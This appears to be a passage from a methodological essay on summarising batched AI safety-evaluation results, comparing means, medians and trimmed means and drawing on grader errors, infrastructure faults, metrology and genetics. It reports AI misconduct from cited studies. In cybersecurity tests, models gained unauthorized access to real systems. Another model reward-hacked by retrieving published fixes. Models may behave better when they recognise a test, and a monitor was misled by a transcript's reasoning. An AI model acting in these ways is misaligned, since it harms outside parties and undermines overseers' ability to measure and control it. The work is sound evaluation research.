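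An evaluator could test these methods directly on safety rates by dividing carefully human-graded transcripts into batches and injecting faults. The faults would have to affect whole batches, because independent faults remove the benefit of keeping batches together. Acharya and colleagues, and Liu and Roberts, corrupted individual scores or evaluations independently.

The test would also need rare events, because the median's tendency to fall to zero does not appear when reference scores are in the middle of a scale. It would need some uncorrupted batches with unusual rates too, because an experiment in which every unusual batch is corrupted will always favour methods that ignore unusual batches.

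Even a well-designed injection experiment cannot show how often an unusual batch is broken in practice, because the researchers choose which batches to corrupt. In the earlier example with 19 batches at 4% and one at 40%, the pooled mean is 1.8 points too high if the unusual batch is broken. If that batch is sound and the evaluator wants the average rate, the median is 1.8 points too low. The median therefore has the smaller expected error only if the batch is more likely than not to be broken. An injection experiment sets that probability to 100%, but in a real evaluation it depends on how often graders, machines and software fail.

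## Faults observed in real AI evaluations

The median of batch means works best when faults are confined to fewer than half of the batches and raise some batch rates while lowering others. Whether real faults meet these conditions depends more on how the faulty trials are distributed across batches than on how many there are.

Suppose 20 batches of 500 trials each have an unsafe-reply rate of 4%, and a grader then wrongly flags 300 safe replies as unsafe. The pooled mean rises to 7% however the false flags are spread across batches, but the median of means and the trimmed mean depend on that spread.

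| Where the 300 false flags fall | Pooled mean | Median of batch means | 10% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one batch | 7% | about 4% | about 4% |
| 60 in each of five batches | 7% | about 4.4% | about 6.2% |
| 15 in each of the 20 batches | 7% | about 7% | about 7% |

In the last row, the grader adds 3 points to every batch mean by wrongly flagging just one in 32 safe replies. The batch means agree with one another as closely as sound ones would, so nothing looks wrong, and no way of combining them gives 4%. In the running example, where two of the 20 batches are also broken, the same grader would leave the median near 7%, because the median limits the effect of those two but the other 18 are all 3 points too high.

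A fault is *confined* if it affects only a few batches. It is *scattered* if it spoils a small share of the trials in every batch, roughly at random. It is *shared* if one cause, such as a common grader or flawed test items, shifts every batch in the same direction. The same defect can be confined in one evaluation and shared in another, depending on how the evaluator draws the batches.

### Faults confined to a few batches

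Some of the clearest examples come from the companies that serve models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared providers of the same open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, averaging four runs per provider. Scores differed between providers for every model tested. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or truncated answers, or cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock never received the setting that controls how much gpt-oss reasons, so the model performed the same at all three levels. For this comparison only, the researchers retried failed requests up to three times and scored any that still failed as wrong.

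If each provider's trials formed one batch, these faults would stay within batches, as the median requires. The median also requires that bad batches be a minority, which is less certain. Epoch AI names ten providers with at least one of these faults, although not every model was affected on all ten. Lost and truncated answers also tend to bias results in one direction. They lower capability scores, and they make a model look safer if the evaluator counts an empty reply as a refusal.

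Other faults are limited to certain servers and dates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went wrong. If an evaluator had run all 20 batches in that hour, the fault would have been scattered across them, affecting roughly 16% of the trials in each. An evaluator who ran one batch a day for several weeks might have had a few bad batches and many clean ones. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the affected share also differed greatly between the platforms that offer Claude. Routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a faulty server tended to stay there.

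Graders can fail in a similarly uneven way. Besides injecting corruption, Acharya and colleagues counted how often their software could not read a language-model judge's scores and recorded zeros instead. Across 13 judges, this happened for an average of 0.6% of the HelpSteer 2 replies and none of the UltraFeedback replies. On the multilingual comparisons in HelpSteer 3, the average was 3.4%, but the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed 33% of the time and accounted for about three-quarters of the 13 judges' failures. Three Claude models also judged HelpSteer 3, and including them raises the average to 6.0%, which implies that those three failed about 17% of the time.

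With one batch per judge, most of these failures would be in four of the 16 batches. But a judge that fails a third of the time does not produce an obvious outlier. If unreadable verdicts count as safe, a batch with a true rate of 4% records about 2.7%. A sound batch of 500 trials can easily record 2.7% by chance, so a filter based on batch means would keep the faulty batch. Counting parser errors would reveal the problem immediately.

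Safety filters can cause faults that are limited to one subject. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters that block some requests before the model answers. The testing company Vals AI ran its benchmarks with an option that passed blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that counting blocked questions as failures instead lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56%.

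Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. Whether a biology batch is then contaminated depends on the estimand. The batch is valid for estimating what users can obtain from the product, because users meet the same filter, but it is contaminated for estimating how Fable 5 itself responds, because the replies come from the less capable model.

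### Chance, crashes and missing trials

Repeated runs of the same evaluation can differ by several percentage points even when nothing is faulty. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the 500 software problems in SWE-Bench-Verified. It tested three models, each with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, and in one case the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

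Chance is enough to explain the variation between runs where the published figures allow a check, so a 6-point gap need not mean that some runs, treated as batches, are bad. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of problems on average and 15.5% in all five attempts. If the problems' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard model for varying probabilities, these figures imply a standard deviation between runs of about 1.4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5. For another agent, Devstral-2, the same calculation gives 1.2 points, and they measured 1.1. These runs look like sound batches with a common rate, so the plain mean is the better estimate.

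Differences in settings have larger effects. With one of the two agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. If an evaluator ran some batches at each temperature, the two groups' scores would differ by 11 points even though neither group was faulty.

Crashes are a scattered fault, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) shows that their effect is hard to predict. The study used Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents complete tasks on a command line. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard and that infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. Their system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses. The engineers then ran the same Claude model on the same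 tasks under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits.

Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict resource limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without limits. Up to three times the recommended resources, the change in the success rate was small enough to be chance, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no limits, errors fell by only 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher without limits than under strict ones.

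The last part of the gain came mostly from a change in what the agents could do. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing the usual Python packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before they write any code. Other models work out the mathematics with the standard library and need far less memory. None of the six settings is a broken batch, so a median across them would give the success rate at an intermediate level of resources. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

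Crashes could distort a safety rate more than a capability score. An agent that refuses a harmful task needs almost no memory, while one that carries it out may install packages and run large programs. Crashes could therefore fall mainly on trials that would have been unsafe, and counting them as safe would hide the unsafe behaviour. If the true unsafe rate is 4%, crashes in 5.8% of trials could in principle hide every unsafe trial in every batch.

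Trials that never run cause a related problem. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench-Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. If a safety test lost 23 of its 500 trials in the same way, and 19 of the 477 that ran produced unsafe replies, the observed rate would be 4.0%. The rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 3.8%, if every missing reply was safe, to 8.4%, if every one was unsafe. Taking a median of the trials that ran would not narrow that range.

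### Faults that every batch shares

Flawed test items affect every batch that includes them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use it.

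Splitting such a benchmark into batches would not isolate the broken tasks. If an evaluator randomly split the 731 tasks into 20 batches, each batch would have about 36 tasks, of which about 11 would be broken. The chance that a given batch had no broken tasks is less than three in a million. If every batch instead repeated the full set of tasks, every batch would contain the same broken tasks.

The flaws bias scores in both directions. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, and some prompts are vague or misleading, so correct work fails. Other tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. The engineers found this last flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found it in 4.1%. Opposite errors cancel only if they happen to be the same size. A median across batches cannot balance them, because each batch mean already contains both.

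Errors of this kind can also depend on the batch. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese replies by Canadian law. One prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, so the prompt no longer tested for misuse. The same prompt could be valid in a batch that another country's team judged.

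Models can also exploit the way a test is built. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published fix, usually from the web, rather than deriving it. When Jain's team removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, a model from Jain's company, Cursor, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than a point. The fault therefore affects all batches for one model and is nearly absent for another, which also distorts comparisons between them.

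In one case Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a reported bug in the program jq but failed because the test machine had a newer version. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in real use, which would make the measured rate too low. If every batch contained similar clues, all the batch means would be too low, and close agreement between them would not show that the rate was accurate. Jain points out that blocking internet access would not solve this, because a model can infer from the task itself that it is being evaluated.

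### Grader errors in safety evaluations

Most of the evidence from safety evaluations is about graders. Vij and colleagues compared a language-model grader with human annotators in each of the ten languages, and the two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of them.

| Language | Replies on which grader and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
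| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The grader often accepted these replies, which makes the model look safer than it is. An evaluator with one batch per language would have errors in most batches, many in the same direction. In the extreme case where the languages share a true rate and every disagreement is a harmful reply the grader missed, the median of the ten batch rates would be 7.5 points too low, and the mean between 6.8 and 8.8 points too low. The real bias was smaller because some disagreements went the other way, but the median offers no clear advantage over the mean. The institutes avoided the problem in their published safety rates by treating the human judgment as final.

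*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examines whether models' safety depends on language and on the period a request refers to. Two safety experts checked 270 of the automatic grader's verdicts and found that it had missed 26 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged ten safe ones. These errors partly cancel, but the recorded unsafe rate in this sample is still 5.9 percentage points too low. The paper therefore presents its published rates as lower bounds.

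Different graders can share a bias. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, three of the four graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies. For one of them, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by about 14 to one with one prompt and 20 to one with another. Giving it worked examples reduced the ratio to about five to one. ChatGPT, the fourth grader, erred in the opposite direction. With one batch per grader, the median would reflect the bias of the three lenient graders.

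One grader's safety filter blocked it from judging some replies, disproportionately those that were violations. Leaving these replies out biases the measured violation rate downwards. If 4% of replies are unsafe and a grader judges all the safe replies but only half of the unsafe ones, the measured rate is about 2%. If the same grader scores every batch, every batch has this bias.

Grader accuracy also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. These grading errors would be confined to a few batches if each harm category had its own batch and only a few categories were hard to grade, but they would affect every batch if each one mixed the categories.

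The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four safety graders with human labels on replies to harmful requests. Many of the requests used jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safety training. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the graders did little better than chance. For plain requests, the HarmBench grader correctly judged 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from the larger Gemma-27B. These figures are not error rates for a whole evaluation, because the sample was unusually hard. People labelled only replies that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the many obvious refusals that any grader would get right.

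The most important finding for aggregation is that the graders tended to make mistakes on the same replies. On some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and wrong. The researchers also measured the fourth grader's accuracy on replies that the other three had all misjudged. The paper gives full figures for three graders in that position, whose accuracy was 51% to 59% overall but only 17% to 30% on those replies. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

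Scattered false alarms can also cause a large error when an evaluator records whether a model *ever* complies. Some jailbreaks send up to 10,000 variations of a request, and evaluators usually count the attack as successful if the grader flags any reply. If a grader wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, 1,000 attempts produce at least one false success 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors inflated the apparent success of one such attack so much that, in one comparison, correcting for them moved it from the most effective attack to the least effective.

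### Where data are missing

The evidence that faults are confined is strongest for provider errors, serving bugs limited to certain dates, parser failures in a few judges, and filters that block particular subjects. Nearly all of it comes from capability tests, quality scoring or ordinary use. None of these sources reports how many batches were broken in a batched safety evaluation, so they don't provide a typical value of ε.

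The grader studies come closest to showing whether errors cluster, but they often report only pooled totals. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports its 36 errors as one total, so it is unclear whether they were spread evenly across languages or concentrated in one. Vij and colleagues report disagreement by language, but they ran each language only once, so it is hard to tell a lasting weakness of the grader from a problem with that run. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but has not measured the effect. If it is large, batches run at busy hours would differ from the others for reasons unrelated to the model.

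These sources also do not show how often an outlying batch is broken, and the choice between mean and median depends on that. To find out, evaluators would have to investigate every outlying batch and publish the results, including cases where they found no fault in the grader, software or logs.

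## Cases in which the unusual batch was the finding

The main objection to robust aggregation in safety work is that dangerous behaviour may appear in only a few batches, so a method that limits the influence of unusual batches may discard the behaviour the evaluation was meant to find.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 sound batches of 500 trials, with each batch covering a different situation. In 99 situations the model never fails, and in the last it fails half the time. The pooled mean is then about 0.5%, or 250 failures in 50,000 trials. The median of the batch means is zero, and so is any trimmed mean that removes at least one batch from the top. Merging batches, which helps when failures are rare everywhere, does not help here. Ten blocks of ten batches would include one with a mean of about 5% and nine with a mean of zero, so the median would still be zero.

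The robust estimates would barely change if the problem were much more common. The median stays at zero until 50 of the 100 batches have a 50% failure rate, when the average is already 25%. A 10% trimmed mean stays at zero until 11 batches have that failure rate, when it rises to about 0.6% and the average is 5.5%.

The pooled mean gives the correct average failure rate but doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in one situation. A model that failed once in 200 trials in every situation would also score 0.5%. The pooled mean also depends on whether the evaluator happened to test the dangerous situation. If 1% of situations are like this one and the evaluator picks 20 at random, there is an 82% chance that the sample includes none of them, in which case every summary is zero.

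### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

A set of cybersecurity tests in 2026 shows that a run can be both faulty and important. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs by four models. In each run, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

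The seven runs were faulty as measurements because the test assumed a closed environment and did not have one. In one run, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a second misconfiguration prevented it from ending the task. Someone estimating how often models solve such exercises would have good reason to exclude all seven.

They were still important evidence about the models. Anthropic calls the misconfiguration the proximate cause but concludes that it "exposed a second failure", misaligned behaviour that its pre-release audits had missed. The report describes two forms of this behaviour: recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

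No average would have drawn attention to these runs. Anthropic found the incidents by searching individual transcripts. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six of the seven runs, or 0.004% of the transcripts searched. If those transcripts had formed 282 batches of 500, at least 276 batches would have contained no incident. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, and an automated first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

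### Deciding whether the fault explained the behaviour

The July report treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic changed its view after studying the transcripts further. In the most serious case, researchers showed separate copies of the model, Claude Mythos 5, each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it pointed to a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said the system was real after only about 1% of its actions.

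The researchers also replayed the run from a key decision with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model said its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it.

The same kind of fault exposed different problems in other models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the target 69% of the time, and 23% of the time when researchers added a notice that access was not permitted. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it stopped in only about 5.5% of replays from that point.

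Another test suggests that Mythos 5's behaviour did not depend on the misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate evaluation, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

Anthropic then built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. So behaviour that is very rare across all transcripts can be common in one kind of situation, as in the 100-batch example. The rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke harmful actions. The models also took these actions only after concluding, correctly, that the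 setting was fake.

A broken task can lead to misconduct by leaving a model no honest way to succeed. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. An evaluator who deleted every broken task before reading the transcripts would remove many of the situations that show whether a model stops when it should. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its standard pre-release testing.

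### When the choice of summary changed the conclusion

The September report also shows how a median can hide differences between models. Anthropic ran 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, five times each, and a grader scored every run from 1 (best) to 10. Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all had a median of 1, but their means were about 2.4, 1.7 and 1.6. A mean of 2.4 implies that at least ten of Mythos Preview's 60 runs scored above 1. The problem was visible in the median for Mythos 5, which was 4, because biased reasoning was common enough to affect the middle of the distribution.

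With few batches, the choice between mean and median can reverse a ranking. In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 30 tasks, ten of them about safety. They measured the share of adversarial prompts that produced an unsafe reply. The table shows their results for four models on five subjects (economic crime, violence, copyright violations, self-harm and sexual crime), with means and medians calculated from the published rates.

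| Model | Mean of five subjects | Median | Worst subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 38.9% | 21.6% | 97.1% (copyright) |
| o3-mini | 36.9% | 21.6% | 67.6% (self-harm) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 29.7% | 85.7% (copyright) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% | 29.7% | 32.4% (violence) |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks less safe than o1 by the median but safer by the mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 have the same median even though their worst subjects differ by more than 50 points. Chance cannot explain o1's copyright result, since 34 of 35 prompts succeeded. A grader that flagged every copyright reply cannot explain it either, because the grader flagged only 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 35 replies.

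The benchmark also reports averages over the worst few tasks, a compromise between the overall mean and the single worst result. In one summary of safety changes, the median was −2.1 and the mean −2.9. The average was −6.5 for the worst five tasks and −8.2 for the worst three, and the worst task changed by −11.3.

Worst-case figures tend to be too high because the evaluator selects batches whose results are high partly by chance. If 20 sound batches of 500 trials all have a true rate of 4%, the highest batch mean will average about 5.7%, and the mean of the highest three about 5.3%. Running the worst batch again and using only the new trials removes this selection bias, but not recurring faults such as a broken grader.

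A forecasting study shows both the median and the mean failing on the same data. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared two versions of Llama-3.1-70B, one before and one after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Both versions forecast 100 simulated epidemics in which infections grew rapidly until an intervention reversed the trend. The error score measured the distance between the whole predicted distribution and the outcome. At the longest horizon, the researchers summarized the effect of the extra training in four ways:

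| Summary | Effect of the extra training |
|---|---|
| Median error | 1.19 times as large |
| 10% trimmed mean error | 360 times as large |
| Mean error | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ times as large |
| Series with at least ten times the error | 41% |

Merrill and colleagues observe that the median removes the upper-tail effect, which is their main finding for this model. The median barely moved because the large increases affected fewer than half of the series. For the larger 405B model, large increases affected 63% of the series, and the median error was 33.9 times as large. The mean doesn't reflect the typical effect any better, because a few absurdly large forecasts determine it.

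When the researchers used series with steady growth and no crash, the mean, trimmed mean and median errors rose by factors of 1.16, 1.20 and 1.21, and no single series' error rose tenfold. The three summaries agreed because the effect was similar across series. A large gap between the summaries is therefore a reason to look at the individual results.

### Estimating the extremes directly

If the danger lies in a few situations, an evaluator can estimate the extremes themselves. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They define three measures of risk over n queries:

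- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once.

Their method forecasts the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores the share S(ψ) of queries above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

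log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to only the ten highest scores in the test, at least some of which a trimmed mean would discard. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries.

In their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries and extrapolated from it. The curve described ordinary queries well but was a poor guide to the worst ones, underestimating the worst-query risk 72% of the time across their settings, compared with 34% for the method that used only the highest scores.

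The forecast relies on ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries the test happens to include. It is also vulnerable to contamination, because a grader that flags every reply would put the queries it grades into the top ten. The forecasts assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries, and this assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) includes a related calculation of the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above a threshold τ. If F is the share of queries with a risk at or below τ, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ. In the 100-batch example, if each new query comes from a randomly chosen situation and τ is 10%, F is 0.99, and 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one from a dangerous situation.

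### Reporting the outliers beside the median

Defenders of robust aggregation can reply that an evaluator can use the median to describe typical behaviour, investigate every batch far from it, and report those results beside it. In the 100-batch example, the evaluator would report a typical rate of zero and one situation with a rate of 50%, which is more informative than a mean of 0.5%.

A robust centre also makes unusual batches easier to find. Suppose three of 20 batches have a rate of 40% and the other 17 a rate of 4%. The mean of the batch rates is 9.4% and their standard deviation is 12.9 points, so the three high batches are only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. A common rule that flags anything beyond three standard deviations would miss them, because they inflate both the mean and the standard deviation. The median is 4%, and at that rate sampling variation alone would produce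 a standard deviation of 0.88 points for batches of 500. The high batches are about 41 of these standard deviations above the median.

Investigating an unusual batch helps only if the investigation is reliable. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning in the transcript led it to treat the setting as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An evaluator who uses a language model to sort faults from findings could dismiss a real finding for the same reason.

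Comparing batch means also fails when each batch contains at most one or two serious events, as it would have in the search of 141,000 transcripts. To find events that serious, the evaluator has to search individual transcripts as well, regardless of the batch means.

### Which decisions need which rate

The right summary depends on the decision. The last column below applies to the 100-batch example, assuming all 100 situations are equally common in use.

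| Decision | Quantity needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Has an update changed the model's behaviour in ordinary situations? | Typical rate | 0% |
| How many failures should a company expect per million requests? | Average over deployment | 0.5%, or 5,000 failures |
| How likely is at least one failure in 1,000 requests? | Aggregate risk, from the same average | 99.3% |
| How many situations need further safety work? | Share of situations above a threshold | 1% |
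| Is the model safe to release if failures in one situation could be catastrophic? | Worst case | 50% |

The third row uses the average because the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^1,000 when requests are independent draws from all 100 situations. Using the median instead would give a chance of zero.

An average over deployment also needs weights that reflect real use. If the dangerous situation, with its worst-case failure rate of 50%, accounts for one request in 10,000, the average falls to 0.005%, or 50 failures per million requests. If attackers discover the situation and raise its share to a tenth of all requests, the average rises to 5%. The more freely attackers can choose the situation, the closer the average comes to 50%.

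## Experience with medians and trimming in other sciences

Researchers outside AI have long had to decide whether an outlier is an error or a real effect. National measurement laboratories face this problem when they compare their standards, and geneticists face it when they estimate a causal effect from many gene variants. Banks used a trimmed mean to set LIBOR, an interest rate on which many loans and other contracts depended, and some of their traders tried to manipulate it.

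### Laboratories that disagree by more than their stated uncertainty

Countries check their measurement standards against one another in *key comparisons*. *A Survey of Key Comparisons* (Hornikova and Guthrie, 2006) calls these time-consuming but necessary for international trade. *The evaluation of key comparison data* (Cox, 2007) considers a simple design in which one stable object travels from laboratory to laboratory. Each laboratory measures the same property and reports a value with a standard uncertainty, its estimate of how far off the value is likely to be. The organisers combine the values into a reference value.

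Metrologists usually start with a weighted mean, weighting each value by one over its squared uncertainty. This gives the most influence to the most precise laboratories, but also to any that understate their uncertainty. *Interlaboratory consensus building* (Mana, 2021) reports that metrologists still debate how to judge the participants in that situation.

In *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002) suggested testing whether the results are consistent before trusting the weighted mean. The standard test divides each laboratory's squared deviation from the weighted mean by its squared uncertainty and adds up these ratios. If the stated uncertainties are right, the total should be close to the number of laboratories minus one.

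Suppose four laboratories report 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a fifth reports 10.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05. The fifth has half of the total weight. The chi-squared test gives 74, when about 4 would be normal, so at least one stated uncertainty must be too small.

| Method | Reference value | Influence of the fifth laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 10.30 | Half of the weight |
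| Median | 10.00 | Counts only as one high value |
| Largest consistent subset | 10.00 | None |
| Random-effects model | 10.13 | About a fifth of the weight |

The *largest consistent subset* is the largest group of laboratories whose results pass the test, here the first four. A *random-effects model* keeps all five and assumes that every laboratory has an additional error of unknown size. Metrologists call this "dark uncertainty" because the laboratories' stated uncertainties don't include it. In the example it is about 0.36, larger than any stated uncertainty, so the five weights become nearly equal. The standard error of the reference value rises from 0.04 to 0.16, which better reflects the disagreement between laboratories.

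No one can tell from the values alone which one is right. If four of five laboratories share a flawed technique and the fifth has a better one, the median and the consistent subset both suppress the best measurement. The choice is harder when there are few participants. *Consensus Building* (Koepke, 2019) uses the example of seven laboratories that measured cholesterol in human serum.

Official guidance has not settled on one method for every case. In its guide, the CCT, the international committee for thermometry, considers four statistical models and judges random effects the most appropriate. It also calls the agreement behind key comparisons "terse, ambiguous and under-determined" about what the reference value means. *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) explains NIST software that lets the user choose the method.

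For evaluation batches, this consistency test serves the same purpose as the variance comparison in Jain and Orlitsky's filter, and it would probably flag the same two bad batches in the running example. An evaluator can calculate each batch's chance error from the pooled rate and the number of trials, without relying on anyone's judgment.

However, a laboratory's stated uncertainty is supposed to cover every known source of error, including errors from its instruments. The formula for a batch's uncertainty covers only chance error. With 50,000 trials per batch and a rate of 4%, chance error is 0.09 percentage points, so sound batches in different languages could easily fail the test if their true rates differed by half a point. The subset rule would then discard good data, as a strict filter does, and larger batches make this worse.

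Key comparisons also have a common value because every laboratory measures the same object. CCQM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013), guidance for chemical measurements, covers only the calculation of a single reference value for one property of a material. Evaluation batches in different languages, however, need not have a common rate.

Evaluators could copy the practice of sending the same object to each laboratory in turn. If every grader scores the same 500 transcripts, which people have already labelled, any disagreement must come from the graders. This would not reveal a faulty machine or show how the model behaves in another language. Evaluators could also copy the way key comparisons report results. The procedures that Bich and colleagues proposed give both the reference value and each participant's deviation from it, so an outlying laboratory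 still appears in the report.

### Gene variants and the weighted median

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited differences to study causes of disease. For example, some gene variants slightly raise cholesterol. Since people inherit variants more or less at random, comparing carriers with non-carriers resembles a clinical trial. Researchers divide a variant's effect on heart disease by its effect on cholesterol to estimate how cholesterol affects heart disease. Repeating this for many variants gives them many estimates of the same effect.

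A variant is invalid if it also influences the disease in some other way. Its estimate is then wrong no matter how many people take part, like the rate from a contaminated batch. The conventional method takes a weighted mean of the estimates, and even one invalid variant can bias that mean.

Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, proposed a weighted median instead. Researchers sort the estimates, weight each by one over its variance, and find the point with half the total weight on either side. As the number of participants grows, the result approaches the true effect if valid variants carry at least half the weight. *Sensitivity Analyses for Robust Causal Inference from Mendelian Randomization Analyses* notes that this differs subtly from requiring half of the variants to be valid, and that neither condition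 is clearly more plausible in general.

Bowden and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets with 25 variants for each setting to compare the method with the weighted mean and with MR-Egger regression, which fits a line to the variants' effects. MR-Egger can work even when every variant is invalid, but only if the unwanted effects are unrelated to how strongly the variants influence the exposure (cholesterol, in the example above).

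The table gives results for 20,000 participants when the true effect was zero and all the unwanted effects pushed in the same direction. Each entry is the average estimate, followed in brackets by the share of datasets that wrongly showed an effect, which should be 5%.

| Chance that a variant is invalid | Weighted mean | Weighted median | MR-Egger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, unwanted effects unrelated to strength | 0.134 (15.0%) | 0.026 (4.9%) | 0.003 (6.1%) |
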